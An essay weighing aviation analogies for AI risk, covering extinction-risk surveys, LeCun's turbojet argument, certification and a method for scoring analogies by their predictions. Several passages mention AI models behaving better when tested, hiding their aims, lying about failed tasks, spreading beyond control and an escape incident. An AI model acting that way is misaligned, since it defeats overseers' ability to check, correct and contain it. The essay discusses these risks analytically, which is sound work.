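Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, popularized the boarding comparison in their 2023 talk *The AI Dilemma*. They said that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that humans "go extinct from our inability to control AI", and compared this to getting on a plane after half of its engineers gave the same odds of a crash. Raskin repeated the comparison on NBC that March. The presenter, Lester Holt, answered "Leave me at the gate!", according to the forum post *Video Link*.

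The figure comes from a 2022 AI Impacts survey that 738 researchers answered. Only 162 of them were asked about inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10%, so at least half of them gave 10% or more. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts responds to the complaint that this is a handful of people by noting that it assigned the versions of the question at random. A random sample of 162 is still rather small, and the share who gave 10% or more has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

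AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers to three versions of the question, each about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Cause of the outcome | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 149 people, median 5%, mean 15.7% | 1,321 people, median 5%, mean 16.2% |
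| Human inability to control AI | 162 people, median 10%, mean 20.5% | 661 people, median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | Not asked | 655 people, median 5%, mean 14.4% |

Harris and Raskin's figure therefore held up when four times as many people answered the same question. But Harris and Raskin used the version of the question that got the highest answers, and they left out its mention of disempowerment. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and sees some evidence that the share is low.

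About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part in its 2023 survey. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. She suggests in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that less senior people, who get less email, are more likely to reply. AI Impacts points out that the median was also 5% among respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI. That is a good answer to the suspicion that worried people inflated the result, but it doesn't address Mitchell's point about seniority.

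Later surveys asked different questions. In summer 2024, University College London surveyed 4,260 researchers. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9% saw more risks. When asked what worried them most, researchers told "a very different story" from extinction, according to UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* These results don't contradict the earlier ones. In 2023, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

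Researchers may have become more worried since 2023, when 35% of those surveyed said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In a survey covered in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys may have reached different kinds of researchers, so the size of any change is uncertain.

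Most of these researchers also weren't building the plane. They had published papers at AI conferences, but many had not helped develop the most powerful models. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, is a closer match. He puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. After he said so in September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) revived the comparison with a hypothetical in which Boeing's head of safety gives the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

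### A crash rate and an opinion

The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in about 40 million airline flights in 2024, or roughly one in six million. If one flight in ten crashed, there would be about 11,000 crashes a day. But a crash rate and a researcher's estimate are very different kinds of number:

- A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of flights. Nobody has any extinctions to count, or any superintelligent AI systems to divide them by.
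- Two statisticians with the same flight records will get the same rate. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, notes that the middle 90% of the 1,321 researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%.
- A crash rate doesn't depend on the wording of a question. Extinction through loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, yet researchers gave it a higher median.
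- A crash rate is for a single flight, whereas two of the three survey questions cover the whole future.

The last difference makes the comparison look worse than necessary. Someone who takes 1,000 flights in her life has about a 0.017% chance of being on one with a fatal accident. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts LeCun's estimate of the risk from AI lower than that, at under 0.01%. A 10% risk is still almost 600 times as high as the risk from a lifetime of flying.

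Examples of rare events can change people's estimates. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when the question came with examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning. AI Impacts replies that the effect has been seen only once, and that someone who means 0.0001% would be unlikely to write 5%. Still, a researcher who had just read the airline figures might give a lower estimate.

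Published estimates can also look like a consensus when language models repeat them. Kauk put the general version of the question to 241 models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. He thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published polls. Someone who asked several chatbots might wrongly think each had estimated the odds independently.

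The most serious objection to the boarding comparison is that an engineer who gives a plane a 10% chance of crashing presumably knows of a defect, while an AI researcher who gives the same figure may mean only that she has no idea. Axios similarly says that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. But few people would board a plane whose engineers had no idea whether it would crash. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who treats uncertainty as reassuring, though it can't show that the risk is 10%.

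The analogy also leaves out the reason for the flight. A patient flying to the only hospital that can save her might accept a 10% risk, and some optimists see AI that way. But she would be deciding only for herself, while AI companies are deciding for everyone.

Nobody appears to have tested whether the plane analogy makes the argument from expert opinion more persuasive. In AI Impacts' polls, the argument without the analogy came last at raising estimates of risk.

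### LeCun's turbojet

LeCun also describes passengers boarding an untested plane, but he thinks nobody would develop AI that way, while Harris and Raskin think AI companies are doing something like this. He told TIME that Yudkowsky talks as if engineers in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet, skip the tests, put a thousand people in it and hope it didn't blow up. "Of course, that would be stupid," he said.

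In another version, quoted by TechSpot, he compares asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before turbojets had been invented. 21st Century Chronicle also quotes his conclusion that turbojets were "eventually made incredibly reliable and safe". He has a point, because many of the problems jet engineers solved came from details of designs that didn't exist in 1930.

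But someone could agree with everything LeCun says about turbojets and still think it is time to worry about AI, because the comparison doesn't show how far along AI is. Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, the first jet aircraft flew in 1939, and the first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, began carrying passengers in 1952. A worry that was premature in 1930 was urgent by 1951. LeCun had a separate reason for thinking that AI was still at an early stage. He considered large language models an "off-ramp" from the road to real intelligence. Many people who build AI now see it differently. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They also see a real risk that progress will outrun people's ability to understand or control the results.

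His argument also assumes that people survive the failures and learn from them. Engineers learned what was wrong with the Comet airliner only after two crashes that killed 56 people. In January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air near Elba. The airline grounded its fleet, and engineers fixed everything they suspected. Flights resumed in March, and about two weeks later a second Comet broke up. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal tore, which showed that the cause was metal fatigue. A redesigned Comet carried passengers across the Atlantic in 1958.

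The engineers' first guess was wrong, but they could make a second one because the disaster had killed only the people on board. TIME's editor added a note to LeCun's remarks saying that trial and error in aviation had killed thousands of passengers. Unlike aviation, AI development might not be able to continue after a disaster.

Suppose developers have to learn from 50 serious failures before AI is as reliable as a jet, and each failure has a 1% chance of being one from which humanity can't recover. The chance of getting through all 50 is

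0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%.

If the chance per failure is 0.1%, the result is about 95%. The result depends heavily on that chance, and aviation offers no way to estimate it because no plane crash could have wiped out humanity.

LeCun's supporters can reply that the chance isn't the same for every failure. Companies release AI in steps, early models are too weak to do irreparable damage, and developers study what goes wrong. For example, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its development of advanced models after the Hugging Face incident.

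The same incident exposes a weakness in the reply, because it began in a test and damaged another company, which a jet engine breaking on a test stand doesn't do. It is also unclear whether lessons from weaker models will carry over to stronger ones. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". If he is right, developers may not have time for many more steps.

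### Certification and accident investigation

Aviation became safe through regulation and accident investigation as well as engineering. A regulator has to approve the design of a new type of aircraft before an American airline can carry passengers in it. For large airliners, the usual standard is that a failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. After a crash, investigators recover the flight recorders and publish what they find so that the same thing doesn't happen again.

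The main problem with applying aircraft certification to AI is that it depends on knowing how the machine fails. Engineers can measure how often a pump or a sensor breaks and calculate the chance that several break at once, but nobody can calculate the chance that an AI model will try to escape human control. A model may also behave better when it detects a test, whereas an aircraft flies the same with or without an inspector on board.

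Even in aviation, certification sometimes fails. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The American regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing. As with the Comet, the fault wasn't fixed until after a second crash.

After the second crash, regulators grounded the MAX worldwide within days. An AI company can shut down a model even faster if it runs only on the company's own computers. But the company couldn't shut down the kind of agents Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warns about, which would earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. A regulator couldn't easily halt the whole industry either, because the world lacks the tools to slow it deliberately, according to the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*.

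Defenders of the comparison can answer that people in aviation also learn from near misses. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report these confidentially to a system run by NASA. A similar system for AI would collect reports of smaller failures, which would be useful even if the worst failure were unsurvivable. But it would help only if there were some warning before the worst failure, and a model that hid its aims might give none.

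### Wings that don't flap

The flapping comparison is about whether machine intelligence is possible. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use it in their standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, where they write that artificial flight succeeded once inventors stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics. It is a good reply to someone who says a machine can't be intelligent because it has no neurons.

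The weakness of the aircraft analogy is that researchers have no theory of intelligence as well tested as aerodynamics. Aerodynamics explains why flight depends on the shape of a bird's wing and not on its feathers, but researchers can't be sure which features of the brain they can leave out. The Wright brothers also learned from birds, whose twisting wingtips helped them work out how to steer.

This comparison can support either side too. A pessimist can say that AI doesn't need human feelings or consciousness to outperform people, just as a jet doesn't need feathers to fly faster than a falcon. An optimist can say that engineers reproduced birds' ability to fly without reproducing their hunger, so AI can have human intelligence without human ambition. LeCun makes a similar argument without using the bird analogy. He told TIME that the desire to dominate belongs to social species with hierarchies,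 and that orangutans are clever but lack it.

The optimist's version has the bigger problem. Unlike aircraft, which were not trained on records of bird behavior, language models learn from human writing and may pick up ambition along with grammar. An AI with no desire to dominate might also seek control as a means to some other goal.

### The same history on both sides

LeCun could agree with Harris and Raskin about every fact of aviation history. All three would presumably refuse to board an untested jet, and all know that jets became safe. One could accept both comparisons and conclude that AI can be made safe but isn't yet ready for everyone to use. They disagree about whether developers can test powerful AI without exposing everyone to the risks, and facts about aircraft can't settle that question.

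Aviation has such a long and varied history that a speaker could find a frightening or a comforting story in it whether or not AI is dangerous. A resemblance between AI and aircraft is therefore, by itself, hardly evidence for either side. The moonshine story has the same problem, because Russell chose it for its ending.

A particular mapping from aircraft to AI can still be useful because it depends on assumptions that people can check. LeCun's assumes that people will survive AI failures and understand them, and Harris and Raskin's assumes that researchers' estimates reflect some knowledge of the danger. Either assumption could be wrong. Choosing between the mappings requires working out what each predicts about AI and testing those predictions.

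## How to test an analogy by its predictions

In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, such as moving fast along a crooked path, melting metal and killing animals. He knew that metal points attract laboratory electricity, but not whether they attract lightning. Since the two agreed in everything he could compare, he thought points would probably attract lightning too, and wrote "Let the experiment be made." In 1752 French experimenters drew sparks from a pointed iron rod during a thunderstorm.

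People who compare AI to something else often have a list like Franklin's, but they rarely propose an experiment.

### Which resemblances matter

The philosopher Mary Hesse used Keynes's terms to sort the features in such a list. The *positive analogy* consists of the features we know the source and target share, and the *negative analogy* consists of the known differences. The rest make up the *neutral analogy*, which included the attraction of points until the experiment. The table sorts the features of LeCun's comparison of AI with airliners in the same way.

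| | Airliners (source) | AI (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Engineers test early versions, see them fail and change the design | Developers do the same |
| Negative | An airliner flies the same way with or without an inspector on board | A model may behave better when it detects a test |
| Neutral | Investigators can usually find the cause of a crash | Unknown for the most serious failures |
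| Neutral | A fix keeps working in later aircraft | Unknown for much more capable models |
| Neutral | No crash can wipe out humanity | Unknown |
| Conclusion | Flying became very safe | *AI will become very safe* |

Counting similarities and differences wouldn't show how good the argument is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of arguing that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was. But cold makes life harder, so the microbes are a better reason to expect life on ancient Mars.

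Hesse therefore required a causal link in the source between the shared features and the conclusion, and no known difference in anything essential to that link. Franklin's argument would fail her test, because he knew of no mechanism connecting his twelve features with the attraction of points. The philosopher Paul Bartha has a more flexible version with two conditions:

- *Prior association*: in the source, there is a clear connection between the shared features and the feature that the argument projects onto the target. It can be a cause, but also a mathematical proof or some other kind of connection.
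- *Potential for generalisation*: there is reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no known difference breaks it.

LeCun's analogy easily meets the condition of prior association, because a known chain of causes runs from each crash to a safer design. The potential for generalisation is more doubtful, because developers may wrongly conclude that a fix has worked if the model can tell when it is being tested. This would break the chain if tests were their only check, but they can also watch what models do in ordinary use. So the analogy is a reason to take LeCun's view seriously, but not to be confident that AI will be safe, because that depends on the three neutral rows.

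John Norton, another philosopher, doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones. He thinks facts about the target determine whether an analogy holds. When Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, he inferred that the moon has mountains, because sunlight strikes mountaintops first on Earth. The inference was sound because light and shadow work the same way in both places. If Norton is right, facts about training determine whether a fix carries over to a more capable model, and the history of aviation is at most a reason for researchers to investigate the question.

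### A procedure

Nobody appears to have put rival AI analogies through a full test of their predictions. It could have five steps.

1. **Write the mapping.** It should include the chain of causes in the source as well as the matching parts. "AI is like an airliner" is too vague to test.
2. **List the disanalogies.** The person who holds the analogy marks the ones that would break the chain. If she leaves one out, she can't use it later to excuse a failed prediction.
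3. **Derive dated predictions before anyone knows the results.** Each one needs a probability, a deadline and a named judge.
4. **Ask people who hold rival analogies to answer the same questions.** They should choose their own probabilities, since an opponent might get them wrong. A question to which everyone gives the same answer can't separate the analogies.
5. **Score every prediction, including the failures.**

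A good way to choose the questions would be to score them by how much their answers would change people's forecasts, as the adversarial collaboration on AI risk did with possible cruxes.

The *Brier score* is a common way to score such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.49. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

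The test should also include two forecasts that use no analogy, one that nothing will change and one that the current trend will continue. Suppose someone who compares AI to airliners correctly predicts steady improvement. If extending the current trend would have produced the same forecast, her success is not evidence that AI resembles an airliner.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer retrains its models so that they stop lying about tasks they have failed to complete. The question is whether, by the end of next year, an outside evaluator will find that the company's next major model lies about this less than half as often, on tests that the developer hasn't seen. These probabilities are invented:

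- Someone who holds the airliner analogy expects fixes to last, and says 70%.
- Someone who compares training to natural selection expects good behaviour to break down in unfamiliar situations, and says 30%.

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result if one analogy is right, divided by its probability if the other is right. If the evaluator does find the improvement, the ratio is

0.70 / 0.30 ≈ 2.33.

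An observer updates her beliefs by multiplying her odds by this ratio. If she began with even odds, her odds are now 2.33 to 1 in favour of the airliner analogy, a probability of 70%. If the improvement doesn't appear, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 0.43 and her probability falls from 50% to 30%.

| Belief in the airliner analogy beforehand | If the fix carries over | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 10% |
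| 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 80% | 90% | 63% |

All three observers shift their views in the same direction but still disagree, so one result wouldn't end the argument. If the airliner forecaster's 70% is accurate, it would take about nine independent questions like this one, on average, for the evidence to favour her analogy by 20 to 1. Five results in her favour would be more than enough, giving a ratio of about 69 to 1 (2.33⁵), while three for her and two against would give a ratio of 2.33 to 1.

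The observer's estimate of the danger should change as well, but by less. Say she puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% if the airliner analogy is right and 30% if the natural selection analogy is right. With even odds between them, her P(doom) is 16%. After the fix carries over, it is

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 30% = 10.4%.

This assumes that one of the two analogies is right. If neither is, both forecasters may do badly, and comparing them would only show which did less badly.

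Now suppose the airliner enthusiast predicts nothing in advance, but claims after the result comes out that his analogy predicted it. If the fix carried over, he says engineers always solve such problems in the end, and if it didn't, he says early jets failed too. He would claim success whichever analogy was right, so the likelihood ratio is 1 / 1 and the observer should stay at 50%.

Reinterpreting only some failures as successes is nearly as bad as reinterpreting all of them. If he reinterprets 80% of his failures, he announces a success with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94 if his analogy is right and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 if the rival is right. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.09, down from 2.33 without reinterpretation, so an announced success should raise the observer's confidence in his analogy only from 50% to 52%.

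### Does structure improve forecasts?

There is some evidence that people forecast better when they use analogies systematically. It comes from conflicts and government policies, not from AI.

Green (2004), in *Structured analogies in forecasting*, describes a procedure in which experts list as many analogies as they can and rate how similar each one is to the new situation. They then match each analogy's outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new situation. An administrator, rather than the experts, turns these answers into a forecast. This could be useful in the AI debate because experts would have less opportunity to steer the forecast towards a conclusion they already favour.

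Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, compared two ways of forecasting decisions made in eight conflicts. Experts using unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time, rising to 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Those experts may have been better forecasters anyway, so the 60% doesn't show that thinking of a second analogy would help everyone.

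*Value of Expertise For Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* compares 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices for eight real conflicts. The experts using unaided judgement did little better than the novices, and the more experienced experts did no better than the less experienced ones.

A later test found a smaller benefit from analogies. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts to forecast the results of two policies in an EU country, a laptop subsidy for students and internet safety training for parents. Twenty used unaided judgement. Another 20 recalled and rated analogies, then made the final forecasts themselves, and were 8.4% more accurate on average. They recalled only about one analogy each, and some recalled none. Those who recalled two or three seemed to be more accurate.

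Ten other experts gave anonymous forecasts, saw a summary of the group's answers and then revised their own, which improved accuracy by 27%. The largest improvement, 54.4%, came from five experts who met in a restaurant, compared their analogies and agreed on a forecast. That was a single group, so its success may have been luck. Green and Armstrong, by contrast, found that collaboration didn't help.

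*Reference class forecasting* replaces a few memorable analogies with a count of how similar cases turned out. The forecaster starts from that record, then adjusts for what is special about the new case. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team that was writing a school textbook and expected to finish in about two years. When he asked one of them about similar teams, the man recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team took another eight years.

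Planners of large projects now commonly use this method. Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues found that rail projects had cost about 45% more than planned on average, so a planner whose engineers estimate £1 billion might start from £1.45 billion. Forecasting tournaments funded by American intelligence agencies also provide some evidence for the method. Volunteers who had less than an hour of training, which included looking for comparison classes, were about 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained volunteers. The training also covered other techniques, so the improvement can't be attributed to comparison classes alone.

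The historian Ernest May, who studied how statesmen misuse analogies, and the political scientist Richard Neustadt worked on a method for officials with little time. According to War on the Rocks, they wanted to slow the "plunge toward action" in a crisis. Officials would list what they knew, what was unclear and what they presumed. When someone brought up an analogy, they would also list how it resembled the current situation and how it differed. The political scientist Alexander George says Neustadt and May warned strongly against relying on a single analogy.

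There seems to be no controlled test of whether these lists improve decisions. George Ball gave Johnson's government a good list of differences between Korea and Vietnam, but it didn't stop the escalation. Separating what is unclear from what is presumed would still be useful in arguments about AI. For example, LeCun's supporters would have to say whether they know that people can recover from every AI failure or are presuming it.

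### How forecasts of AI have fared

The 2022 persuasion tournament is the most careful test so far of what superforecasters and experts expected from AI. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
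|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each row and multiplying the four ratios gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. That would be strong evidence if the questions were independent, but one burst of progress in language models probably explains most of the four outcomes. If they amount to a single outcome, the ratio is between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

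Across all the resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated green technology, the experts by more. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year directly from the air by 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that trends continue. The median of everyone's forecasts did better. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. Part of the reason is that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Still, someone who thinks an analogy gives her special insight into AI should expect a simple trend line to be hard to beat.

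More recent forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. At the end of 2024, the median estimate of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. According to Todd, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years before the researchers' median estimate.

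Todd expected faster progress than most people did, but he still underestimated it. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. He says this was partly because progress had sped up in 2024 and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

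Some forecasters instead overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, was a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that the quantities it covered had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75%. They were grading their own work, but they still found that it had predicted progress too fast. Todd also counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

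None of these exercises tested an analogy directly. The participants gave probabilities without having to say what they were comparing AI to.

### Speed and catastrophe

The results count against inferring from earlier technologies that AI's abilities would grow slowly. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Forecasts based on that observation would have been accurate for carbon capture but were poor for AI in mathematics.

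Comparisons with electricity have fared better, because they are mainly about how slowly organisations adopt a technology. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd agrees that large effects haven't appeared. But other measures of adoption have exceeded forecasts. Superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and it had reached $100 billion by July. People who use the electricity analogy could say in advance how large a rise in productivity, and by what year, would count against it.

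Faster progress also weakens LeCun's claim that it is too early to worry about safety. It is weaker evidence against his claim that engineers will fix the failures, since better AI might help them do it.

Errors in predicting the speed of AI progress don't settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because people who agree about speed can disagree about whether humans can control AI. Suppose a worried expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% if progress is fast and 20% if it is slow, while a sceptic says 0.2% and 0.1%. Both initially think fast and slow progress are equally likely. When they learn that progress is fast, the worried expert's estimate rises from 30% to 40% and the sceptic's from 0.15% to 0.2%. Both have responded correctly to the news, and the worried expert's estimate is still 200 times the sceptic's.

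In its forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions and how high they rated the long-term risks. Accurately predicting benchmarks by 2025 therefore doesn't make someone an authority on extinction by 2100. The accuracy scores cover only 38 questions, so the tournament could have missed a weak correlation.

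A catastrophe would also depend on how governments, companies and voters respond, which is harder to predict than test scores. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) looks back at a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo predicted what 2026 would be like. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to develop into agents that carry out tasks. But he expected a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological blocs, and neither happened as he described. *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with each other.

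Nardo points out that extending a line on a graph won't show whether the United States and China will negotiate or race. Historical analogies may be more useful for questions like that, since Green and Armstrong's experts were predicting decisions made in conflicts.

### Cases without a precedent

One objection to this approach is that superintelligent AI would be unique, so it has no reference class. In a sense every event is unique, and experts can still think of cases with something in common, as they did for the laptop subsidy that Nikolopoulos and colleagues studied, although no similar scheme had come before it. But researchers could find out how many students bought laptops, whereas nobody can observe how often superintelligent AI leads to catastrophe.

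A test can check only the steps that lead to an analogy's conclusion. If fixes carry over from each model to the next for several years, the airliner analogy becomes more credible, but someone still has to argue that fixes will carry over to a model more intelligent than its developers. That argument gets easier to make as the tested models get more capable, provided the developers can trust the tests.

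Another objection is that choosing a reference class restarts the dispute over analogies. A sceptic counts new technologies, almost none of which threatened human survival. A worried expert counts species that met a more intelligent competitor, many of which died out. Each can call the other's class irrelevant, so a frequency is no better justified than the analogy used to choose its class. Reporting the frequencies for both classes is more honest than picking one.

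But predictions could help settle the dispute. Even Todd, with good data and a narrow question, had to choose between the trend before 2024 and the trend after it. Nobody could have settled that in early 2025 by discussing which period the future would resemble more. The next 18 months settled it, because the two trends implied different scores. The sceptic and the worried expert could look for similar questions about the control of AI, though these are harder to write than questions about test scores.

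The most persistent objection is that AI is different. Critics can use this to dismiss any precedent, and sometimes they will be right. For example, AI might be able to redesign factories, which electric motors couldn't do. But the objection can't be tested until the critic says which causal link in the precedent the difference breaks, and what should happen as a result. "AI can do the new jobs that automation creates" meets that standard, because it implies that displaced workers will have more trouble finding work than they did after earlier inventions. "A superintelligence would find a way around any obstacle" doesn't, because no result from today's models could count against it.

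She may reply that her claim concerns only future AI and that today's models are too weak to test it. That position is consistent and might be true. But then she can't cite the Hugging Face escape as confirmation, because she wouldn't have counted a year without escapes as evidence against her.
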